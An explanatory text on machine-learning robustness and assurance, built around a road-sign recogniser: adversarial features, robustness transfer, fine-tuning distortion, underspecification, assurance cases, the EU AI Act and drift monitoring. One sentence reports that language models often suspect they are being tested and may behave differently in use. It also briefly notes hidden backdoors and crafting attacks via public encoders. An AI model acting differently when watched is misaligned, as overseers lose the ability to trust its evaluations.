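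In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) tries to connect superposition with non-robust features. The experiment used the same kind of small network, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones representing non-robust features. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings tested, while the ordinary network dropped none at two of them. Elimadi concludes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a network drop non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store.

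The design makes this result less surprising. The weak features had values of at most 0.2, while the attack could make a total change of very roughly 0.9 or more, easily enough to overwhelm any of them. The task was also to reconstruct the input, so there was no label for a feature to predict. "Non-robust" therefore means little more than "weak" here, whereas Ilyas and colleagues used it for features that help with classification.

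The explanations are compatible, but their relative importance in full-size networks is unknown. Superposition can't be the only cause, because the classifier that averages 1,000 pixels has only one feature and is still easy to attack. Stevinson and colleagues likewise conclude that superposition is enough to make a model vulnerable but isn't necessary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the evidence ranges from artificial models with known features to indirect measurements in trained networks.

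### Does a new model inherit the extractor's robustness?

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) retrained parts of adversarially trained networks on ordinary images. Retraining only the last layers did not reduce robustness, but robustness dropped suddenly as they retrained more of the network. This suggests that the robustness was mostly in the feature extractor.

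The researchers then reused extractors for new tasks. Each row of the table describes a frozen extractor with a new linear head, which they trained without any attacked images. They attacked the models with 20-step PGD, limiting perturbations to 8/255 for extractors trained on CIFAR-100 and 5/255 for those trained on ImageNet.

| Extractor's data | Extractor's training | New task | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
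|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 83.05% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | CIFAR-10 | 72.05% | 17.70% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 90.49% | 0.01% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | CIFAR-10 | 88.33% | 22.66% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | CIFAR-100 | 72.84% | 0.05% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | CIFAR-100 | 68.88% | 15.21% |

The robust ImageNet model was about 27% accurate under attack on ImageNet, so most of its robustness carried over to CIFAR-10. However, a similar network trained against attacks on CIFAR-10 directly reached 53.11%. Reusing a robust extractor takes little compute but provides limited robustness, and it is most useful when data for the new task are scarce. With few images per category, it gave a better average of clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training on the new task.

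Robustness also transfers better when the new task resembles the old one. An extractor trained on half of CIFAR-100's categories gave 25.16% accuracy under attack on that half, but only 15.86% on the other half. For the sign company, an extractor hardened on road signs would probably pass on more robustness than one hardened on general photographs.

### When stable features guarantee a stable answer

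Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved that stable features can guarantee a robust answer from a linear head. Let *g*(*x*) be the features of an image and *W*ₖ the head's weights for answer *k*, so that the score for that answer is *f*ₖ(*x*) = *W*ₖ · *g*(*x*). Let *y* be the answer with the highest score. No allowed perturbation δ can change this answer if every one of them satisfies

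$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2\;\le\;\min_{k\neq y}\frac{f_y(x)-f_k(x)}{\|W_y-W_k\|_2}$$

The left side is how far the perturbation moves the features. The right side is the top answer's lead in score over a rival, divided by the length of the difference between their weights. Suppose "no overtaking" scores 7, its only rival, "no lorries with trailers", scores 4, and the difference between their weights has length 2. The features then have to move by at least (7 − 4)/2 = 1.5 before the answer can change. They have to move further if they don't move straight towards the rival, so an image can fail this condition and still be safe.

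A related theorem limits how much an attack can raise the average loss. For a set of *n* images,

$$\frac{\text{average loss under attack}-\text{average clean loss}}{C\,L(W)}\;\le\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\delta}\|g(x_i+\delta)-g(x_i)\|_2$$

*L*(*W*) measures the size of the head's weights, and *C* limits how fast the loss can change when the scores change. Nern and colleagues call the right side the *adversarial sensitivity* of the extractor. Developers can estimate it before they have a head or any labels. They also have a reason to keep the head's weights small, since large weights amplify any movement of the features.

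The theorem's bound is very loose in practice. In six tests with robust extractors, the right side was roughly 12 to 55 times as large as the left. The bound is more informative for ranking datasets than for its exact values. The ImageNet extractor had a sensitivity of 2.75 on a set of landscape and street photographs, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on pictures of clothing, and the increase in loss under attack followed the same order. However, developers have to find the worst δ with an attack. If the attack misses it, the estimated sensitivity is too low and no longer provides a guarantee.

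The theorems don't prove that a head on unstable features must be fragile, because the head could give those features no weight. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) report in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* that this is hard to do with an ordinary extractor. They trained linear heads on attacked images, which should teach the head to avoid fragile features. With extractors that had no adversarial pretraining, accuracy under attack stayed below 5% on both CIFAR-10 and Caltech256, a set of photographs of everyday objects. Starting from CLIP, which learned from a far larger dataset, didn't help. Fine-tuning the whole network on attacked images worked better, but accuracy under attack was still well below what the same method achieved with an adversarially pretrained network.

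Ordinary extractors also differ in robustness. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared eight versions of ResNet-50. Seven had learned by *self-supervision*, which uses images without labels, for example by matching altered copies of the same picture, and one had learned from labels. The researchers measured the share of accuracy that each version lost under attack, first on ImageNet and then on other image sets with a new linear head. The two losses were closely correlated, with coefficients between 0.79 and 0.94 depending on the attack and the type of correlation.

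Eight models are a small sample. The attacks must also have been fairly mild on average, because these models kept 43% to 54% of their ImageNet accuracy, while the ordinary models tested by Shafahi and colleagues dropped to almost zero. The correlations are useful for choosing between ordinary extractors, but even the best of the eight isn't robust.

The link also depends on what developers build around the extractor. After fine-tuning, the correlation for attacks tailored to each image was only 0.12 to 0.36. It was also weak for segmentation, where a model labels every pixel. On one segmentation dataset, all eight models lost 73% to 78% of their score under attack. The researchers suspect the attacks mostly exploited the added segmentation layers.

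### How fine-tuning can spoil good features

Fine-tuning is usually more accurate than linear probing, which trains only the head, when the test images resemble the training images. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) tested whether this advantage holds under natural shift. They used ten pairs of familiar and shifted test sets, four of which shared ImageNet as the familiar set. On average, accuracy on familiar data was 85% for fine-tuning and 83% for probing, but on shifted data it was 59% for fine-tuning and 66% for probing.

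Probing outperformed fine-tuning most under large shifts. After training on sketches, fine-tuned models recognised 55.5% of photographs, clip art and paintings of the same kinds of object, while probed models recognised 79.7%. On satellite images, models trained on North America and tested on Africa and Europe scored 32.0% with fine-tuning and 36.6% with probing. Fine-tuning did better under the two mildest shifts, ImageNetV2 and a similar remake of CIFAR-10's test set.

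A worked example with only two inputs shows how fine-tuning can do this damage. Suppose the right answer is always *y* = *x*₁ + *x*₂. The extractor has two weights, *b*₁ and *b*₂, and produces a single feature, which the head multiplies by *v*:

$$\text{prediction}=v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$$

Pretraining has set both extractor weights to 0.707, so the feature already weights the two inputs correctly and only needs scaling up. The only training example is the input (1, 0) with the answer 1, and the head starts at zero. For road signs, *x*₁ might be a cue that occurs in Austria and *x*₂ an equally important one that occurs only in Germany.

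Linear probing keeps the extractor fixed and raises *v* until *v* × 0.707 = 1, so *v* = 1.414. The model then correctly predicts 1.414 × 0.707 = 1 for the unfamiliar input (0, 1).

Fine-tuning changes the extractor as well. The loss on the training example is (1 − *vb*₁)². If the training software takes extremely small steps, an idealisation called gradient flow, the weights change at the rates

$$\frac{dv}{dt}=2(1-vb_1)\,b_1,\qquad \frac{db_1}{dt}=2(1-vb_1)\,v,\qquad \frac{db_2}{dt}=0$$

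The weight *b*₂ never changes, because *x*₂ is zero in the training data. The other two rates imply that *v*² and *b*₁² grow by the same amount, so their difference stays at its starting value of 0 − 0.5. Training stops when the prediction for (1, 0) is right:

$$v^2-b_1^2=-0.5\qquad\text{and}\qquad vb_1=1$$

The solution is *v* = 0.884 and *b*₁ = 1.132. For (0, 1), the fine-tuned model predicts 0.884 × 0.707, or about 0.62, although the right answer is 1. Fitting the Austrian example increased the weight of the Austrian cue, and the head stopped growing before it was large enough for the German cue. Kumar and colleagues call this *feature distortion*.

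Stopping earlier would not help. The prediction for (0, 1) is always 0.707*v*, and *v* only rises during training, so the prediction is never better than 0.62. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this for linear models. If the pretrained features are good enough and the shifted data differ from the training data in directions that training never covered, fine-tuning from a random or zero head does worse than probing throughout training. In their experiments, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and probing 67.1%, even when they used the shifted test data to choose the best stopping point and step size.

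The distortion is less clear in real networks than in the example. On a set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by an average of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The theory predicts that familiar images' features move more, but in the example the unfamiliar input's feature doesn't move at all. Features in a deep network depend on shared parameters, so training on one kind of image also affects others.

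### Training the head first

Kumar and colleagues address this problem by training the head with linear probing before fine-tuning the whole model. In the example, probing sets *v* to 1.414, which already fits the training data, so fine-tuning changes nothing and the prediction for (0, 1) stays at 1. A fairly good starting head also helps. If *v* starts at 1.3, fine-tuning ends with a prediction of about 0.94.

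| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Probing, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The combined method was nearly ten points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on shifted data and slightly more accurate on familiar data. It also moved the features of the animal photographs much less, by about 0.001. Probing adds little computation. For ImageNet, the researchers halved the length of each stage so that the combined method used no more computation than ordinary fine-tuning.

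The combined method did not always score highest. On familiar satellite images, it scored 51.8%, compared with 56.5% for ordinary fine-tuning. In one test on object subtypes missing from the training data, it scored 62.3% and probing alone scored 63.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The method also relies on good pretrained features. A poor extractor may need large changes, and ordinary fine-tuning can then beat probing even on shifted data.

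A well-trained head can also help preserve robustness to attack if the extractor already has some. Hua and colleagues started with an adversarially pretrained extractor, trained a linear head on attacked images, and then adapted the model, again on attacked images. Compared with starting from a random head, this raised clean accuracy by an average of 3.88 points and accuracy under attack by 2.44 points across five datasets.

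The sign company could train a model on Austrian signs with each of the three methods Kumar and colleagues compared, then test each model on signs from a country left out of training. If the company chose by accuracy on other Austrian signs, it would often pick fine-tuning, even if fine-tuning had made the model worse at reading German signs.

### One extractor in many products

An extractor that the sign company can download is also available to its competitors. The same extractor, also called an encoder, may be used in road-sign recognisers, photo search and factory cameras. Developers add different heads to it, but a weakness in the shared features can affect every product.

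Sharing an encoder can undermine backup systems. Suppose a car compares the answers of two recognisers from different suppliers, each of which misreads 2% of signs. Both would misread one sign in 2,500 if their errors were independent, but one in 50 if a common encoder made them misread the same signs. Shared errors can occur without an attacker. The CLIP models that Kempf and colleagues trained without doodles of certain objects had almost no ability to recognise such doodles, and a product built on one of these models could easily have the same gap.

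A public encoder also makes attacks easier to prepare. An attacker can download it and alter an image of one sign until its features match those of another sign, without access to any product that uses the encoder. Ilyas and colleagues used this kind of matching to build one of their training sets. With an ordinary model, the altered images still mostly resembled the pictures they started from. If a product uses the encoder unchanged, its head will receive nearly the same features for the altered image as for the other sign, so it will probably give the same answer for both.

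Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so an attack prepared on the public copy may stop working, but some weaknesses seem to persist. Çağatan and colleagues also tested *universal perturbations*, single patterns that an attacker can add to any image. The models that lost the most accuracy to such patterns on ImageNet also tended to lose the most after fine-tuning on other tasks, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.93. These correlations compare the size of the losses and don't prove that the same pattern would work on every product, but they suggest that a developer can't rely on fine-tuning to remove this kind of weakness.

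Using a different encoder in the backup system should help, though perhaps less than hoped. Ilyas and colleagues found that attacks on a ResNet-50 also worked on networks with other designs, especially those that learned most from the mislabelled images. This suggests that those networks used many of the same non-robust features as the ResNet-50. Two encoders trained on similar photographs may therefore share weaknesses even if their designs have little in common. Before treating two recognisers as independent, the company should count how often both fail on the same sign, using both German photographs and images attacked through each encoder.

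## Why is testing the finished model not enough?

Suppose the sign company has fine-tuned version 4 of its recogniser and tested it on German photographs that it kept out of training. The score is above the required 97%, and the company now has to decide whether it needs any other evidence before it sells the product. *Assurance* is the work of producing and judging evidence that a system is fit for a stated use. The argument for assuring the whole development pipeline, and not just the finished model, has four premises:

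1. Faults can enter at any stage, from the requirements to the latest update.
2. Some faults leave no trace in a final test.
3. A test covers only the conditions that the testers tried.
4. The system and its surroundings change after release.

If these premises are true, the company also needs evidence about how it built the model and how the system behaves in use. All the premises are plausible, but they don't all support the same kind of extra work.

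### Where faults enter

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) surveys methods for producing evidence that a machine-learning component is safe enough for its intended use. It divides the lifecycle into four stages and lists what the evidence from each should show.

| Stage | What the evidence should show | Example for road signs |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | The data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate | A dataset of German signs is not relevant to a car for UK roads |
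| Model learning | The model performs well, is robust, and can be reused and interpreted | A downloaded feature extractor can bring its faults with it |
| Model verification | The tests are comprehensive, relevant to the context and comprehensible | Tests with real kinds of weather say more than tests with altered contrast |
| Deployment | The model is fit for purpose, tolerable and adaptable | The rest of the car can cope with an occasional misread sign |

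Completeness is the hardest of these to establish. Ashmore and colleagues want the data to cover the system's normal surroundings, failures in its other parts, and attacks. For example, a fly on the camera lens is part of the normal surroundings and a cracked lens is a failure, and the model may receive pictures affected by either.

A final test can miss faults because the company builds it with the same pipeline as the model. If the company forgets cyclist-crossing signs when it writes the requirements, neither the training images nor the test images will include them, and the omission won't lower the score. A perfect test would catch every fault that mattered, wherever it came from, so the fact that faults enter at different stages doesn't by itself show that a final test is inadequate.

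### Equal scores, different models

A pipeline is *underspecified* if it could produce many models that have nearly the same error R_P(f) on held-out data from the training distribution but different errors R_Q(f) elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found this problem in image recognition, medicine, genetics and language processing. A company that checks only R_P can't tell such models apart, so which one it sells depends on chance.

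Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. In a standard model, infected people pass on a disease at rate β and stay infectious for an average of *D* days. Early on, almost everybody can still catch the disease, and the number of infected people *I* changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt}\approx\left(\beta-\frac1D\right)I$$

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference β − 1/*D*. For example, β = 0.3 with *D* = 10 and β = 0.7 with *D* = 2 both give 0.2 per day, so both fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and less than 5% with the second. Testing the forecasts on more early data would not help to choose between the two pairs.

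Image classifiers have millions of parameters, so there is much more room for this kind of ambiguity. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, which determines the random choices in training. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model pretrained on 300 million images. The table shows average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

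| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary images barely predicted its score on corrupted ones. Pretraining on more data made BiT much more accurate, but its copies still differed.

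The largest differences occurred under synthetic corruptions at their strongest setting. On ObjectNet's real photographs, the copies of ResNet-50 were almost equally accurate but often disagreed about individual images. On average, two copies gave different answers for 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5% of ImageNet images from the same categories. Some of this increase is unsurprising, since models that are often wrong have more ways to disagree.

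In a medical example closer to a real product, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting values. They then tested the copies on photographs from a type of camera not used in training. Performance varied more between copies on this camera than on the standard test set. In two of the copies, the match between predicted and actual rates of disease was similar for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the new one. The new camera supplied only 287 photographs, but a statistical comparison suggests that the small sample does not explain all of the extra variation (p = 0.007).

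Underspecification differs from the problem with the game-engine texture. The texture predicted the right answer throughout the training data, so every copy of that detector would probably have learned to use it. With an underspecified pipeline, some copies may already do well under the new conditions. The company can choose one of them without giving up ordinary accuracy if it has a test that identifies them.

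### Would a better final test be enough?

D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which measure specific behaviour that an ordinary held-out test doesn't. Testers can compare results between groups, such as patients with different skin types. They can use data from a new source, as with the eye camera. They can also change one detail of an input that shouldn't affect the answer and check whether the answer changes.

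The underspecification study is strong evidence against relying on a single held-out score. But its tests were still run on finished models, so it doesn't show that a company has to document every step of training. Records from earlier stages are useful mainly because they help testers decide what to test. The eye researchers could set up their camera test only because they knew which cameras had taken the training images.

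Other faults are harder to find by testing the finished model. A backdoor stays hidden until somebody tries its trigger. Ashmore and colleagues also describe *data leakage*, in which the training data contain information the system won't have in use. In medical records, for instance, patient identifiers may have distinctive values for people whom doctors have already diagnosed. A model that uses these identifiers will do well on any test drawn from the same records and then fail on new patients. Checking how the hospital assigned the identifiers is a more direct way to find the problem than testing the model further.

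### Untried conditions and later changes

A test also says little about rare errors, even under the conditions it covers. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors on *n* independent images is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Testers who see no errors in 3,000 images can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.1%. But if they divide those images equally between 24 types of sign, each type has only 125 images, and they can only be 95% confident that the error rate for any one type is below about 2.4%. Neither limit applies to fog if the testers took every photograph in clear weather.

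Software engineers often deal with untested conditions by measuring *coverage*, the share of a program's code or possible inputs that their tests exercise. Researchers have proposed similar measures for neural networks, but as of 2021, Ashmore and colleagues found no good basis for deciding how much coverage is enough. Evaluators including the UK AI Security Institute found in 2026 that language models often suspect they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests may not represent how they behave in use.

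After release, the supplier may change the camera, a country may redesign a sign, and the company will update its model. People may also change their behaviour in response to the system. These changes can make any evidence from before release outdated, including evidence about the data and training. They are therefore a stronger reason to monitor the system and repeat tests than to document the original training in more detail.

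Good records reduce how much work the company must repeat. If only the camera has changed, the company can keep its review of the requirements and run new tests with the new one. Without records, it can't be sure which of its earlier conclusions depended on the old camera.

### An assurance case for the road-sign recogniser

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Engineers call it a *safety case* if the claim is that the system is acceptably safe. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the UK nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and industries such as carmaking and healthcare have since adopted them.

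The company's main claim is still that, with the country set to Germany, version 4 is right for at least 97% of all signs and at least 90% of signs of each type, by day and night. A short assurance case could support this with one claim from each stage. The evidence in this example is invented.

| Stage | Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The answer list includes every sign the product must recognise | A comparison with the official German catalogue | The catalogue is up to date |
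| Data | The photographs cover the stated conditions | Counts by type of sign, time of day, weather and camera | The records of these conditions are correct |
| Training | Good results don't depend on a lucky random seed | Five copies with similar accuracy by day and by night | The day and night photographs are what they seem |
| Testing | The model is accurate enough | 98.6% on 20,000 unused photographs, and at least 92% for each type | The photographs have the same mix of conditions as German roads |
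| Deployment | The model works in the car as it did in the test | The same answers when the car's own computer processes the photographs | Production cameras match the test camera |
| Updates | The claim stays true after release | Monitoring and a rule for when to test again | The monitor can detect the changes that matter |

An argument must connect the evidence to the main claim. If the test photographs have the same mix of conditions as German roads and were not used to develop the model, accuracy on them is a fair estimate of accuracy on the road. Comparing five copies makes it less likely that version 4 has an unusual weakness. The check on the car's computer is needed because different hardware may represent numbers less precisely, which can change the model's answers.

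Writing out this argument makes it easier to challenge. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published case for an AI system that places evidence directly below the claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Without an argument connecting the two, a reviewer can't see why the case's authors thought their evidence was enough.

### What one wrong assumption does

Suppose the company sorted its photographs into day and night by the time stored in each file. By this measure, 30% of the test photographs were taken at night, the same share as the company expects on the road. But the clocks in many cameras were wrong, and only 5% of the photographs show night scenes. The training photographs have the same fault, so the model was trained on few signs at night. It recognises 99% of signs by day but only 90% at night.

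The test result and the true accuracy on the road are then

$$0.95\times99\%+0.05\times90\%\approx98.6\%$$

$$0.70\times99\%+0.30\times90\%=96.3\%$$

The recogniser passes the test and misses the 97% requirement on the road. Reporting the night score separately would not reveal this. Only one in six of the "night" photographs is genuine, so the score for that group is

$$\tfrac16\times90\%+\tfrac56\times99\%=97.5\%$$

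The camera clock errors affect four pieces of evidence in the assurance case. The counts of night photographs are wrong, and the comparison of five copies at night mostly used daylight pictures. The 98.6% was calculated correctly, but for the wrong mix of conditions. The check on the car's computer only confirms that the car reproduces the same misleading answers. All four depend on the camera clocks when the company uses them to support its claim about night driving, so they are not as separate as they looked.

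The company could have found the error by measuring the photographs' brightness. It could also have had a separate team run the final test with its own cameras. New, real night photographs would have shown that the model was failing, even if nobody had examined the original data. But the company would still have had to look at the training data to find out why.

A monitor in the car might detect that night pictures differ from most of the training data. It would probably have more trouble detecting a fault in the training data itself. If the company had consistently mislabelled one type of sign, pictures of that sign would closely match the training data, so the monitor would not flag them even though the recogniser kept giving the wrong answer.

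### Monitoring without checks on the data

*From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems* (Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, November 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI in physical products such as vehicles and industrial machines, and found this kind of gap. The largest group, 11 studies, dealt with monitoring the running system. Seven dealt with the origin and history of data, and three with protecting training data or model updates from corruption. Checks on data origin and training were only weakly linked to monitoring, and no study covered the whole process from requirements to operation.

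One simulated study in the review shows how a fault can enter a model through the data it learns from. A sensor in a hydraulic system gradually became less accurate while the model kept learning from its data, and the model's recall (the share of relevant cases it detected) fell from 91.1% to 78.3%. Removing the influence of the bad data recovered much of the lost recall. Gopinath and colleagues warn that a monitor using such data as its reference may miss the original fault or detect only a later symptom.

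This warning combines findings from separate studies of data faults and of monitors, and no single experiment in the review traces a fault through the whole pipeline. A single researcher also selected and coded the studies. The advice is still sensible: a monitor needs some reference that doesn't share the model's faults, such as a second sensor or data from a trusted source.

### What should an audit examine?

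An audit judges whether the evidence supports a claim, so auditors need to know what evidence to ask for. In October 2026, Owotogbe and colleagues published 43 requirements for robustness audits, which they derived from 74 papers selected from 2,890 records. The requirements cover the whole pipeline, including the scope of the claim, the quality and origin of the data, stress tests, the independence of the auditor, monitoring after release, and reasons to repeat the audit.

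The researchers then asked 128 practitioners to rate every requirement. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81% were "agree" or "strongly agree". Checking data quality had among the highest agreement, at 87.5%. Deciding which groups to involve based on their exposure to robustness failures had the lowest, at 71.9%. In response to practitioners' comments, the researchers added a 44th requirement, on parts and services from outside suppliers, which the participants did not rate.

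The survey is better evidence that the list is reasonable than that it works. It's hard to disagree that auditors should check data quality, and participants didn't have to choose between requirements. About 57% were aged 18 to 24, and about 81% had three years or less of experience assessing or auditing robustness. Only a third had taken part in an AI robustness audit or assessment. The researchers have not yet tested whether the requirements make real audits more effective.

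### Safety cases for frontier models

Some developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, now include safety cases in their safety frameworks, among them Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The UK AI Security Institute has published sketches and templates for safety cases. Feakins and colleagues argued in March 2026 that much of this work leaves out an essential part of the method. In their view, it mainly justifies releasing a finished model, when it should also explain how decisions during development made the model safe.

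Engineers test aircraft engines, for example by simulating collisions with birds, but these tests are only part of the argument that an aircraft is safe to fly. The argument also relies on how engineers reduced the chance of failure throughout the design. For a language model, a similar argument might describe how the developer changed the training to limit knowledge useful for biological or chemical weapons. If the only evidence is that testers found no dangerous behaviour, the argument depends entirely on how well they searched.

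The criticism fits much but not all of the work it describes. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some newer proposals briefly discuss training and risk assessment, and that the tests themselves are often rigorous. The comparison with aircraft is also limited, because engineers can often calculate how a stronger part will affect an engine, while developers are much less able to predict how a change in training data will affect a large language model. An assurance argument for a model therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished product than one for an engine would. This unpredictability is also a reason to record what happened in training, because the record may help explain a failure that nobody predicted.

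### What law and standards require

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose throughout their lifecycle. It also calls for resilience to faults and to attacks, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article doesn't set a minimum accuracy or prescribe a particular test. Companies that break the Act's rules for providers can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Owotogbe and colleagues note.

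The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment, from 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies.

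Article 15 will not apply directly to the road-sign recogniser, because the Act leaves cars to vehicle-safety law. The European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle-safety rules. The 2026 amendment takes a similar approach to machinery. It also lets the Commission limit the Act's application in sectors whose laws already have similar requirements for AI, as SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains.

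ISO/PAS 8800 is probably the document most relevant to the sign company. It is a technical specification, not a law, for AI in road vehicles, and the International Organization for Standardization published it in 2024. Developers who follow it derive safety requirements for the AI component from the needs of the vehicle, manage the quality of their datasets, test the component, plan for monitoring in use, and bring the evidence together in an assurance argument. It covers the pipeline much more explicitly than Article 15, but a company can do all this and still make a mistake like the one with the camera clocks.

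### Is assurance worth the effort?

Cost is the most immediate objection. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendment only provided more time. Some practitioners in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues also worried about burdening low-risk systems. The cost varies greatly with the product. Fine-tuning five copies of a small road-sign recogniser takes five times the computing power of one, which the company can probably afford. Pretraining several copies of a frontier language model just to compare them would be far too expensive. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained only five copies of the language model BERT for their study, and it had just 340 million parameters.

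It makes sense to spend more on assurance when an error could do more harm, for example if the car automatically adjusts its speed to the limits it reads. Developers can run cheap checks, such as measuring the brightness of photographs, before they pay for new training runs.

Limited access is harder to overcome. The company may have no way to inspect the data behind a downloaded feature extractor, and a supplier may refuse to share its test results. Outside auditors often see even less. With *black-box* access, they can only submit inputs and look at the outputs. After their survey, Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement that auditors identify such outside components and say how the lack of access limits their conclusions. This disclosure doesn't supply the missing information, so the company still has to depend mostly on tests of the finished product for those components.

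Assurance can also produce paperwork without making anything safer. Safety engineers call this *paper safety*, and Feakins and colleagues agree that a badly made safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what a company has already decided. Greenblatt, a critic they cite, argues that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. The camera clock example supports part of this objection. The company could copy the 30% figure into any number of reports without anyone discovering that it was wrong, so someone has to look at the photographs, preferably someone with no stake in the release date.

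The most serious objection is that there is little direct evidence that assurance reduces failures. The practitioners' ratings are opinions. The long history of safety cases in dangerous industries shows that engineers can use them. But those industries also have strict regulators, accident investigations and decades of experience with similar designs, so it is hard to tell how much safety cases contributed to their safety record. A proper comparison would need similar AI products with and without full assurance, and enough failures in both groups to measure a difference.

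The evidence is stronger for some individual checks than for assurance as a whole. D'Amour and colleagues measured differences between models that a standard test had missed, so there is a clear reason to compare several copies of a model under stress. Checking where data came from can reveal leakage that would inflate scores on any test drawn from the same source. For each proposed check, the sign company can ask which fault it would catch and whether the final test would catch that fault anyway. It can also record which checks led it to change the product or delay a release. If several companies published such records, regulators could better decide which checks to require.

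## How can a deployed system tell that conditions have changed?

The sign company has now sold version 4 in Germany. Its cars photograph new signs every day, but nobody labels the pictures, so the company can't recalculate the test score. *Runtime monitoring* means measuring a system's inputs, outputs or performance while it is in use. The company can compare recent photographs as a group with older ones, score each photograph for unfamiliarity, or track accuracy once correct answers become available. Monitoring adds to the evidence from before release but can't replace it, because, as the certification company DNV argues in *AssuranceOps*, dashboards don't specify what the system has to achieve.

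### Comparing recent inputs with a reference sample

A *drift test* checks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution. The company chooses a reference sample, such as the photographs from its final test, and a window of recent inputs, such as the latest 1,000 photographs. It then calculates a number for every photograph, for example its average brightness. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice, looks for the largest gap between the two samples:

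$$D=\max_t\,\big|F_{\text{reference}}(t)-F_{\text{recent}}(t)\big|$$

Here *F*(*t*) is the share of photographs with a brightness of at most *t*. Suppose 30% of the reference photographs and 40% of the recent ones are darker than some level. *D* is then at least 0.10. With 1,000 photographs in each sample, *D* would exceed about 0.061 only 5% of the time if both samples came from the same distribution, so the monitor raises an alarm.

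The result depends heavily on the sample size. With 100 recent photographs, the limit rises to about 0.14 and the test could miss the same change. With 100,000 photographs in each sample, the limit falls to 0.006, and a harmless difference of one percentage point sets off the alarm. The company should therefore decide how large a change has to be before it matters. Repeated testing also causes false alarms. If the company tests 20 measurements every week at the 5% level, it can expect about 52 false alarms a year even if nothing changes.

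*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and similar tests, and receive an alert when a new scanner model appears or a value falls outside its previous range. They could detect two of the failures they found without these tests, because an algorithm's weekly run count had dropped to zero. In one of them, a change to the scans' text description had stopped the software from sending them to the algorithm.

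A drift test on inputs can detect covariate shift if the shift affects something the company measures. A test on the model's answers can reveal label shift, such as a rise in the share of cyclist crossings. Neither test detects a pure concept shift. If a country changed the speed limit that a numberless sign indicates, the photographs and the model's answers would stay the same, but the answers would be wrong. Drift tests also miss rare events, since ten strange signs among 100,000 hardly affect *D*.

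### Scoring single inputs for unfamiliarity

To catch those ten signs, the company has to examine photographs one at a time. *Out-of-distribution detection* gives each input a score for how unfamiliar it is and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score uses the model's confidence. A classifier usually turns its score *f*ₖ for each answer into a probability:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

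The detector flags an image if the highest probability the model assigns to any class is below a threshold. Developers set the threshold using familiar images, for example so that the detector flags 5% of them.

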